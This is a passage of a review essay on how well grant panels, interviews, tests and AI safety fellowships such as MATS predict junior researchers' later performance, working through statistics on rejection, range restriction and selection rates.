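At least one programme seems to have had no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners and losers of a Russian grant for young medical researchers and found no extra papers, citations or higher doctorates among the winners. The paper then pooled this result with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark and found a small positive effect, which it attributed to young scientists who were already publishing a lot before they applied.

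Across these awards, winning an early fellowship does more to keep people in research and competing for grants than to improve their papers. It usually raises the share who stay in research by only a few percentage points, and Rubicon showed no effect on staying.

### What a rejection says about a person

A narrow rejection is almost no evidence about ability. Applicants just above and below the cutoff had similar records before the decision, and those who narrowly missed but carried on did at least as well afterwards as those who narrowly won. Employers should treat someone who just missed a fellowship much like someone who got in, except for what the fellow learned there.

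Rejection in general is a little more informative than a near miss, since most rejected applicants were far from the cutoff. About half of NIH applicants never receive a score, and the near misses all came from the better half. Still, when a programme admits very few people, rejection is the normal outcome and should hardly change anyone's opinion of an applicant. Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, as in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and the programme's ranking correlates at 0.3 with later impact. If both follow a bell curve, the average admitted applicant will end up 0.6 standard deviations above the pool's average impact, and the average rejected applicant 0.04 below it.

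Rejection is not a good sign either, though the NIH study could be read that way. Successful researchers' stories of early rejection come only from people who stayed in research, and Wang and colleagues warn against putting obstacles in anyone's way. Even if their figures are right, a selector would gain very little by favouring a candidate because of a setback.

Rejection mainly harms the people who leave. The field may lose few hit papers. Near misses' papers were 1.21 times as likely to be hits, so near misses as a group would match the narrow winners' total number of hits if at least 83% as many of them stayed. Near misses were 12.6 percentage points less likely to stay, so they would reach that threshold if at least about 72% of narrow winners stayed. This calculation assumes that people who left produced nothing, and the result is the same whether rejection improved those who stayed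 or only filtered out weaker researchers.

But totals are a poor guide where impact is heavy-tailed. If a near miss pushed people out regardless of ability, it would also raise the chance of losing the best person in the group by 12.6 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because those who left tended to have weaker records. That is little reassurance for a fellowship whose applicants have hardly any record and can leave a small field after one rejection without anyone noticing.

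The proposed remedies are inexpensive. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that strong ones don't think reapplying is hopeless. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary of the replication from the Research on Research Institute, also calls for more support for talented people who narrowly miss out. Traag and colleagues suggest specific feedback, mentoring and a faster route to reapplying. Canada's health research funder already gives short bridge grants to some of its highest-ranked unsuccessful applicants, which Traag and colleagues think may be why early winners there had less of an advantage. Neither team tested whether such measures lead people to reapply.

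## How well experts judge junior researchers

Reviewers who cannot reliably rank the applicants near a funding cutoff might still be good at separating strong applicants from weak ones. Expert review is worth the reviewers' time only if they notice something that a publication list does not show, since anyone can count papers.

### Grant panels

The NIH has the largest records on this. Three reviewers read each R01 application closely, and the whole panel then discusses and scores about the top half. NIH staff convert the average score into a percentile among the panel's applications, so an application with a percentile of 5 is in the best 5%.

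In a 2015 paper in *Science*, two economists analyzed 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the citations to papers from each grant and compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) went with 19.6% fewer citations. After they adjusted for the applicant's CV, including earlier papers and citations, degrees, previous grants and institution, the gap was still 14.8%, so the reviewers had seen something in the applications that the CVs did not show. For papers among the most cited 0.1%, the adjusted gap was 22%. Scores predicted citations about as well for applicants within ten years of their doctorate as for more senior ones, which is encouraging for anyone choosing junior researchers.

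Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the scores predict much less. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations (R² = 0.0078), and it identified the more cited half with an AUC of 0.54. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% never earned a citation.

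The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The average grant earned 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, which is small next to the standard deviation of 574. A simple linear fit in the *Science* analysis implies a correlation of about 0.09 between score and citations before any adjustment, and an R² of 0.0078 also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. A 15% gain in citations would matter to a funder backing thousands of grants, but a reviewer comparing two grants with similar scores learns almost nothing from the scores.

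The correlation is so low partly because both analyses cover only funded grants, whose scores fall in a narrow range. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) report in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that the NIH funded 17% of 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008, and that 97% of the funded applications had scores in the best 30 percentiles. They also cite a wartime test for pilots that correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the best test scores.

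The standard correction for range restriction gives a rough estimate of how well the panels might predict citations across all applications. It raises the 0.09 to about 0.26 starting from the full set of funded grants, and to about 0.41 starting from the narrower set that Fang and colleagues used. Both figures assume that scores predict citations equally well along the whole scale, which is doubtful. In the *Science* analysis, the link between scores and the most cited papers was steep among the very best scores and almost flat between 20 and 30. Nobody can test the rest of the scale, because rejected projects were not funded.

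Lindner and Nakamura go further and argue that no study of funded grants can test peer review. NIH staff chose about 15% of the funded projects out of score order and negotiated changes to many projects after the review, so a score may describe a plan that nobody carried out. Both worked for the NIH office that runs the review panels, which gave them a reason to defend peer review, but the problem of range is still real.

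The economists' study in *Science* and the study by Fang's team together suggest that panels can recognise outstanding and poor proposals but cannot rank the ones in between. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* draws this conclusion and notes that the usual funding cutoffs fall in the range where panels do worst. It also says that reviewers and later authors may both favour famous names, which would be a less flattering explanation, for the panels, of the results for the best 2%. Adjusting for applicants' records makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

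Smaller programmes give little reason for more confidence in expert judgement. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* examined the first 117 research groups to win a Hungarian grant. The panel's average scores correlated with the winners' later publications at between −0.12 and 0.09, and none of the correlations were significant. This sample is small and also contains only winners.

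Reviewers often disagree, which limits how well any of them can predict outcomes. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites studies that measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. This correlation was between 0.18 and 0.37 in nine US National Science Foundation programmes, and between 0.38 and 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. A rating's correlation with any outcome cannot normally exceed the square root of the intraclass correlation. For the US programmes, the maximum is therefore between 0.42 and 0.61, even if the reviewers are looking for exactly the right things.

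Panels may also judge the project more than the person, even when an award is meant to pick promising people. The K99/R00 is an NIH award that helps postdoctoral researchers become independent. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* found that reviewers gave most candidates good marks as candidates but scored their research plans across a wider range. The research plan score also correlated most closely with the overall score, at 0.78.

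### Interviews, work samples and other hiring methods

Industrial psychologists have spent decades measuring how well employers judge people. Their measure is predictive validity, and the outcome they predict is usually overall job performance, often as rated by a supervisor. For many years they relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains a revision that the same researchers published in 2022.

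The revision again concerns range restriction. Earlier summaries scaled up their figures to correct for it, using a factor from studies that tested applicants before hiring. But about 80% of the studies they summarized tested people already in the job, whom employers had usually chosen by methods other than the one being tested. Range restriction in those studies was probably slight, so the correction made many methods look better than they were.

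The table gives both sets of estimates for some common methods. The last column shows the range that Sackett and colleagues expect to cover 80% of workplaces.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Range across workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
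| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers against set criteria. In an unstructured one, the interviewer chooses the questions during the conversation. If a programme admitted the top tenth of applicants by structured interviews with a validity of 0.42, those admitted would average about 0.74 standard deviations above the pool in job performance. With unstructured interviews, at a validity of 0.19, they would average about 0.33. Most of the difference comes from preparing questions and a scoring sheet, which takes little work.

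Combining methods also improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the best weighting of six common methods would have a validity of 0.61 and so account for about 37% of the variation in performance.

The estimates are still changing. A newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.23. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking "flawed and misleading" because a gap between two methods might only reflect different amounts of range restriction in the underlying studies. The team that produced the ranking replied that most of the objections concern other choices in the analysis. If the critics are right, some of the true values are closer to the 1998 estimates. Structured interviews rank above unstructured ones in both the 1998 and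 revised rankings, so the advice to prefer them does not depend on which side is right.

These figures apply only partly to fellowships. A work sample or a knowledge test suits people who already know the job, and Sackett and colleagues could not tell whether structured interviews work as well for beginners. A supervisor's rating is also very different from scientific impact ten years later. Nearly all the studies predate AI models that can finish a coding exercise for a candidate, so a take-home task may now predict performance less well than the table indicates.

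### First impressions in AI safety

AI safety has very little data of this kind. One of the few attempts to collect it is in an appendix to Chan (2023), *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a LessWrong post. An anonymous senior safety researcher listed people they had met before 2021 and scored how promising each had seemed when they met and how promising each seemed at the time of scoring, often after looking up what the person had done since. Sixty of these people had been junior and already motivated by AI safety when they met the researcher.

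On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The small average shows only that the researcher was not too generous or too harsh overall. The standard deviation matters more, and it is large given that most scores fell between 5 and 8. The post does not report the standard deviation of the scores themselves, but a value between 1 and 1.5 would be consistent with that range. The correlation between first and later scores would then be between about 0.1 and 0.6, so the first impressions could be anywhere from nearly useless to very good.

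People who had seemed most promising mostly stayed level or slipped a little, and those who had seemed weak tended to rise, as expected from regression to the mean. The two people who now score highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher admitted to being "pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting", but two cases are too few to show that. Even if first impressions correlated at 0.5 with later promise, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the best two people out of sixty had first seemed below average.

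The bigger problem is that the researcher scored both columns at the same time, so the "first" scores are first impressions recalled by someone who already knew how things had turned out. Hindsight usually pulls such memories towards the known outcome, so the real first impressions may have been further off than a standard deviation of 1.37 suggests. The later scores are also one person's opinion, with no independent measure of anyone's work. A mentor or interviewer could do much better by writing down a score on the day and reviewing it five years later.

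Knowing a candidate for longer helps less than one might hope. Beth Barnes, then running the evaluations project at the same organisation, told Chan about feeling very uncertain in most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. Barnes wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to judge than their current ability. Candidates' performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention Barnes gave them. Fellowship mentors face the same difficulty when they score fellows.

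### Stories of rejection

Chan wrote the post partly for people who had given up on AI safety after one rejection, and it describes several setbacks. An organiser at a 2015 workshop told Chan they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute. OpenAI then turned Chan down for internships twice without an interview. Barnes had an unsuccessful research internship, never reached the interview stage for an internship at a big technology company, and twice had a manager choose not to continue working together. Scott Emmons failed to get an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and later became a doctoral student there.

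These accounts show that a rejection does not always end a career. But they come only from people who later succeeded, so they cannot show that selectors are bad at their jobs.

Such stories would be common even if selection worked fairly well. In the earlier example, with 2,200 applicants for 120 places and a ranking that correlates at 0.3 with later impact, the programme would reject about 18 of the 22 applicants who later reach the top 1%. The people it admitted would still be nearly four times as likely as the average applicant to reach the top 1%.

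### Judging research ideas

Selectors often ask applicants for a research proposal, on the assumption that experienced people can recognise a good one. In *TASTE*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether safety researchers agree on which proposals are better. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 short proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of safety experience to judge them. For each question, four of the researchers read the three proposals, scored them from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig, Joren and Benton measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

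| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If their scores were normally distributed, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.1 between two judges. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement reached 68%, a correlation of about 0.5, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. With so few comparisons, the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance. Agreement was 83% when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, but that left fewer than 20 comparisons.

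Baig and colleagues averaged the first scores of a confident researcher and their partner, a common way to reduce noise in judgments, but agreement was 57%, no better than for the confident researcher alone. Transcripts of the discussions suggest why. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Only 17% came from one of them misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix.

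Judges in the experiment compared proposals rather than people, and they probably found it harder to agree than interviewers in an admissions round would. One model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weaker ones, so the proposals were much more alike than fellowship applicants are. Some judges were also working outside their specialties. The 53% agreement rate is therefore not a good estimate of how often two interviewers would agree about an applicant.

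The result does apply to the research ideas in applications. If experienced researchers cannot agree which of two decent proposals is better, whether a reviewer likes an applicant's idea depends heavily on who the reviewer is. Asking reviewers how sure they are and giving less weight to the unsure ones takes little effort, and seems more useful than adding reviewers.

A proposal may not be the applicant's own work. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly included two AI-written proposals among those considered at the meeting that chose projects for Anthropic's next group of fellows. One came last, but the other ranked 37th of 74 against proposals by full-time researchers, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Claude Fable 5, the best AI judge tested, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of a set of clear-cut pairs of proposals, while other researchers matched them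 on 77%.

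## What application data from alignment fellowships predict

Selectors rarely find out whether they judged applicants well. MATS can partly check because it keeps application records, mentors' scores for admitted applicants, and a list of alumni papers. An analysis dated 10 May 2026 combines these records for cohorts 6 through 10, ending with summer 2026.

The analysis consists of 31 short studies of anonymised records, at a public web address separate from MATS's main site. It reads like an internal working document and includes debugging notes. One note mentions CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did much of the work. MATS does not seem to have announced or commented on the analysis, and the recommendations may not be MATS policy.

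The tables look more reliable than the text around them. In the text, MATS says applications explain under 25% of the variation in mentors' scores, but the table just above gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. MATS also describes the summer 2026 programme as already under way, though its *Summer 2026* gives a June start.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Until 2026, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) mostly reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS had an AI model grade applications centrally first. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts:

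| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The first screen removed only applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. The model then graded the rest against a rubric. On the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience in a distant field counted 60% as much as directly relevant experience. About 600 people on this track reached the last stage, along with others from tracks such as theory and policy. In that stage, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted for their own streams.

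The rubric score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among applicants who reached the last stage. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* acknowledges that the 0.82 is inflated. Mentors could not rank people whom the score had already excluded, so the score partly determined the outcome it was predicting. The 0.68 is therefore the fairer figure.

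MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* advises excluding everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of the last-stage pool, but its table does not support the reason given, that mentors "essentially never" rank them. Mentors ranked 32 of the 173 people in the bottom three-tenths (18%), compared with 29% of those in the top six-tenths. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed a quarter of everyone the mentors ranked.

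Some of these low scorers had reached the last stage because of a strong coding test. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked five of the 14 people who advanced this way, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. A minimum rubric score may therefore work for ordinary applicants, provided that MATS keeps other routes open for people whose strengths the rubric misses.

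About half of the last-stage applicants on the empirical track also took a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the test an AUC of 0.63 for predicting mentors' rankings, about the same as the rubric score's AUC for the same people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. However, MATS flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI tools, and those 24 scored as high on average as the best group of honest candidates.

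All of these results compare applications with mentors' choices. To find out whether the mentors chose well, MATS needs a measure of what fellows did afterwards.

### One impression behind four scores

The main such measure is the mentor evaluation. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines whether the four ratings (domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission) contain separate information. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. If the ratings were unrelated, this combination would capture about 25%. In cohorts 6 to 9 it captured 60% to 69%, as it would if every pair of ratings correlated at about 0.5 to 0.6.

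MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects each rating. Alternatively, good researchers may tend to be good at all four things. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second mentor to score the same fellow independently. In either case, the evaluation is close to a single overall judgement by one person.

Mentors also have reasons to be generous, since they chose the fellows and their endorsement helps decide who gets a funded extension. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors, on average, rated their belief that fellows should receive support to continue at 8.1 out of 10. The mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference. If some mentors are more generous than others, part of the variation in scores comes from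 the mentors, and application data can predict that part only if they also predict which mentor a fellow will get.

Mentors' average scores for fellows have also barely changed as MATS revised its selection process. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages between 7.16 and 7.52 for cohorts 6 to 9, and suggests that the quality of the applicant pool is the limiting factor. But MATS was about equally selective throughout, so there was little reason to expect a large improvement. The fellows whom mentors evaluated made up between 7% and 9% of applicants each time, based on the application counts in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Mentors may also score fellows against what they expect of a MATS fellow, in which case a better cohort would not get higher scores.

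The averages also vary somewhat between cohorts. Cohort 9, the first with some central review, has the highest, 7.52, and cohort 8 has the lowest. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, more than chance would usually produce, though some of the mentors were different.

### How much an application explains

MATS used regressions to predict mentors' scores from the application. For cohort 7, the predictors were a coding test, level of education and the number of skills the applicant had at each of three levels (familiar, applied and expert). For cohorts 8 and 9, MATS added central reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

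Adding predictors to a regression raises R² even when they are random numbers, because some will correlate with the outcome by chance. With nine random predictors and 55 fellows, R² would average 0.17. The next table compares the MATS figures with this chance level, assuming the regressions used every listed predictor. The last column applies the standard correction for the number of predictors.

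| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² expected by chance | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Applications had no detectable predictive power in cohort 7. The result for cohort 8 is very unlikely to be luck, but chance alone would produce a result as good as cohort 9's about one time in ten. Part of the improvement after cohort 7 probably comes from the reviewers' four scores. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these scores alone explained 16% of the variation in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. Both figures fall to about 12% after the correction, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

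That is a respectable result for a quick reading of an application. It is close to the 0.37 for early paper counts among new biology PhDs, although those counts were used to predict ten years of papers, while the reviewers were predicting one mentor's opinion a few months later. The correlation would probably be higher across all applicants, since these fellows had been selected partly on the reviewers' scores. As with grant reviewers, noise in the mentors' scores also limits how high the correlation can be.

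The same study tested part of the 2026 method on older applications. An AI model sorted each applicant's experience into the three skill levels, and the counts at each level explained 5% and 6% of the variation in mentors' scores, or about 1% after the correction. The full 2026 rubric uses much more than these counts, and nobody has run it on the older applications. MATS has moved from central reviewers, whose scores had some predictive value, to an AI-graded rubric that nobody has yet compared with fellows' performance. The summer 2026 cohort had no mentor evaluations when the analysis was written.

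Knowing the type of referee added little to predictions of fellows' mentor evaluations. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9. Those with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the others. This gap is borderline statistically significant, but it is one of seven comparisons, and the analysis does not correct for multiple testing. Adding whether a fellow had an AI safety referee to a regression that already included the reviewers' four scores did not improve it at all.

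### The coding test

MATS began using CodeSignal's standard programming tests in winter 2023–24 to save mentors from checking applicants' programming skills. Rocket and colleagues reported that 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. For the three later cohorts, MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares how well the test predicted admission with how well it predicted mentors' scores.

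| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' scores | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

The test helped applicants get into the fellowship but did not predict how well they did in it. MATS calls this one of its most robust findings and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

However, a useful test can produce the same pattern. Suppose a programme gives every applicant a coding test and a research test. The two scores are uncorrelated, and each correlates at 0.40 with later performance. The scores and later performance all follow a bell curve. The programme adds the two scores and admits the top 10%.

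Among the people admitted, the correlation between coding score and performance falls to about 0.10. One reason is range restriction, since nearly everyone admitted has a high total score, and the variance of the total is only 17% of what it was in the pool. The other is that anyone admitted with a mediocre coding score must have a very good research score, so the two scores, which were unrelated in the pool, now correlate at −0.71. Coding skill still matters as much as before, but better coders among the fellows tend to be weaker researchers, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

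With 70 fellows, a true correlation of 0.10 would usually produce an estimate between −0.14 and 0.34, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 800 fellows. Yet dropping the coding test would be a mistake, because people admitted on both tests would perform 0.99 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.70 for people admitted on the research test alone.

The MATS records show signs of this trade-off. Coding test scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as one would expect if weaker programmers got in because they were especially committed to AI safety.

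The example exaggerates the problem, though. Its coding score would predict admission with an AUC of about 0.87, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 at MATS, which gave coding less weight and so narrowed the range of coding scores less. If the example is adjusted to an AUC of 0.73, and the selection process as a whole stays as accurate, a test with a true correlation of 0.40 would still have a correlation of about 0.26 among the fellows. The correlation across the three cohorts together is −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so the MATS test's true correlation was almost certainly below 0.40.

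Under the same assumptions, the combined result suggests a correlation of about 0.13 across all applicants, though anything from 0 to 0.24 would fit. The true correlation could be somewhat higher because the AUCs cover only applicants who took the test (499 of 878 in cohort 7), and MATS may already have screened out weaker ones. It could also be higher because perfect scores were common, at least in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and the test cannot rank people who all got the maximum. The test was probably a weak predictor, which is a good reason to give it less weight but does not show that programming skill is irrelevant.

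MATS still uses coding tests. Its application page for winter 2027 lists a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for the empirical track, an assessment of research taste, and a 20-minute reasoning test for everyone. A task of several hours may be closer to the work fellows do, and the old results provide little evidence of how well it will predict.

The analysis includes one comparison with a measure that MATS did not design, a five-hour research engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI researchers set for applicants to their joint stream. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, results for the 87 people who completed the task correlated at 0.05 with the rubric score and 0.15 with the coding test, and both intervals include zero. These people had already passed several rounds of selection, which may have weakened the correlations, and the sample is too small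 to be conclusive.

### Later papers

Mentors' scores matter less to a fellowship than what people do later. For cohorts 6 to 9, MATS also predicted whether fellows would publish anything after the programme. The AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.78, which would be good for predictions about new fellows, but MATS measured them on the same fellows it had used to fit the models. The samples were also small: 10 of the 21 fellows in cohort 8 had published, and 13 of the 87 in cohort 9.

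By a rough calculation, a model fitted to random numbers would have an AUC of about 0.71 in cohort 6, where the model fitted to application data had 0.72, and about 0.75 in cohort 9, where the application model also had 0.75. In cohorts 7 and 8, which had the fewest fellows, random numbers would have given higher AUCs than the application models had. The application models' AUCs are therefore no evidence that applications predict later papers. MATS acknowledges that these AUCs would be lower for fellows the models had not been fitted to.

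The reviewers' score for publication record contributed most to the models for cohorts 8 and 9, the only cohorts that had the score. MATS recommends keeping it, which is reasonable because past output predicts later output in nearly every study of scientists, but the models add little support.

Most of the strongest fellows also seem to be missing from the models. MATS lists fellows under the last programme they attended, so people who stayed for the extension appear in separate groups, which the models apparently leave out. In cohort 8, that would exclude 75 of 96 people, and the models would then mostly cover fellows who left after the main programme. Cohort 9 is different, but its fellows had had only about six months to publish.

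MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that many applications were missing some information. MATS first excluded everyone with missing information, which removed most fellows from the earlier cohorts, and then filled the gaps with averages instead. Using averages keeps these people in the sample but makes them look more alike than they are.

Research plans, which fellows write during the programme, did no better. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' scores for the plans with later publications. The correlations between the scores and having any paper were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. The three cohorts include 263 fellows, enough to make a true correlation above about 0.15 unlikely.

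This is firmer evidence than the coding test provides. MATS admitted these fellows before they wrote their plans, so selection could not have narrowed the range of plan scores as it did with coding scores. If anything, plan grades had an advantage as a predictor, because Rocket and colleagues listed them among the criteria for the funded extension, which gives fellows more time to write papers.

The plan scores correlated a little better with mentors' evaluations, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The scores may measure something that neither mentors nor publication counts capture, since under the winter 2023–24 rubric fellows had to explain which AI risk their project addressed and how it would help. The scores may also just be noisy. In the experiment with AI-written proposals, experienced safety researchers barely agreed on which of two proposals was better, and MATS's graders in winter 2023–24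 were alumni of the programme.

### Applicants who never became fellows

This analysis cannot show whether some of the 2,077 people who received no offer for summer 2026 would have outperformed the fellows, because rejected applicants have no mentor evaluations. MATS could still compare their later public papers with its alumni's, though this would only cover people who publish.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 people in the 2026 pool who had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages and describes it as much narrower among applicants who reached the last stage. But the gap was still large on the empirical track, where mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants who reached the last stage and 14.6% of the first-timers who did.

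Returning applicants are not typical of the people MATS rejects, because those who came close the first time or have learned a lot since are probably more likely to try again. Still, the result fits the evidence from grant applicants that one rejection is a weak sign of a person's ability. The application form records only whether someone has applied before, not when or how far they got, so MATS cannot yet distinguish people who improved after a rejection from people it nearly admitted the first time.

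## Choosing fellows and hiring on noisy evidence

Fellowships and employers have to act on this evidence to judge a growing number of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's published work on hiring, forecasts that research fellowships will turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. Its author also found, in unpublished research, that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many also take fewer people than they have room for.

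Employers cannot absorb all of these fellows. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so employers look for people who need very little supervision. Some larger organisations had spare supervisors but could not get approval for new posts. These are the interviewees' impressions, and MATS runs a fellowship that supplies the same employers.

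Applying also takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) includes one applicant who spent 22 hours applying to MATS, with 4 on the general application, 13 on mentor applications, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. If just the 600 or so people who reached the last stage on the empirical track for summer 2026 had each spent that long, they would have used about 13,200 hours, or more than 100 for every offer MATS made. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, from a programme with roughly that rate, argues that low odds put people off too easily. At 22 hours per application and a 3.5% chance, applying is worthwhile if a place is worth more than about 630 hours of the applicant's time, or four months of full-time work. Applicants can also reuse many of their answers in other applications.

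### What a 6% admission rate catches

Suppose 2,200 people apply to a programme and it admits the 132 (6%) with the highest scores. Of all the applicants, 22 will later be in the top 1% for performance. If scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, the number of those 22 who get in depends only on the correlation between the two.

| Correlation | Future top 22 who get in | Average later performance of those admitted |
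|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 1.3 (6%) | same as the pool |
| 0.3 | 4.7 (21%) | 0.6 standard deviations above |
| 0.5 | 8.8 (40%) | 1.0 above |
| 0.7 | 14.5 (66%) | 1.4 above |

Most realistic correlations for junior researchers are between 0.3 and 0.5, including those for structured interviews and early paper counts. At 0.5, selection finds almost seven times as many future top performers as a lottery would, but it still rejects 13 of the 22.

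The calculation assumes that the score is equally informative at every level and that the fellowship doesn't change who ends up on top. The score could be more informative at the top, since NIH reviewers' scores separated the very best proposals from the rest better than they separated middling ones. It could also be less informative there if breakthroughs depend mostly on luck in choosing a project, in which case a score might rank most people well and the top few hardly at all.

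A heavy tail need not change these percentages, because they depend only on ranks. It changes how much each person matters. Suppose impact is log-normal, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the score has a correlation r with that logarithm. The share of the pool's total impact that comes from the people admitted is then

share = Φ(rσ − c)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below x, and c is the cutoff on the score in standard deviations (1.55 for the top 6%). Nobody knows σ for AI safety. The next table uses σ = 1, where the top 1% of the pool produce 9% of its impact, and σ = 2, where they produce 37%. Each entry compares a group's average impact with the average for all applicants.

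| Share of impact from the top 1% | Correlation | Top 6% by score | Next 6% by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 9% | 0.5 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 37% | 0.3 | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 37% | 0.5 | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |

Selection adds more impact per place with the heavier tail, but at a correlation of 0.5, the people the programme turned away still account for about 71% of the pool's potential impact.

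### Floors, repeated looks and lotteries

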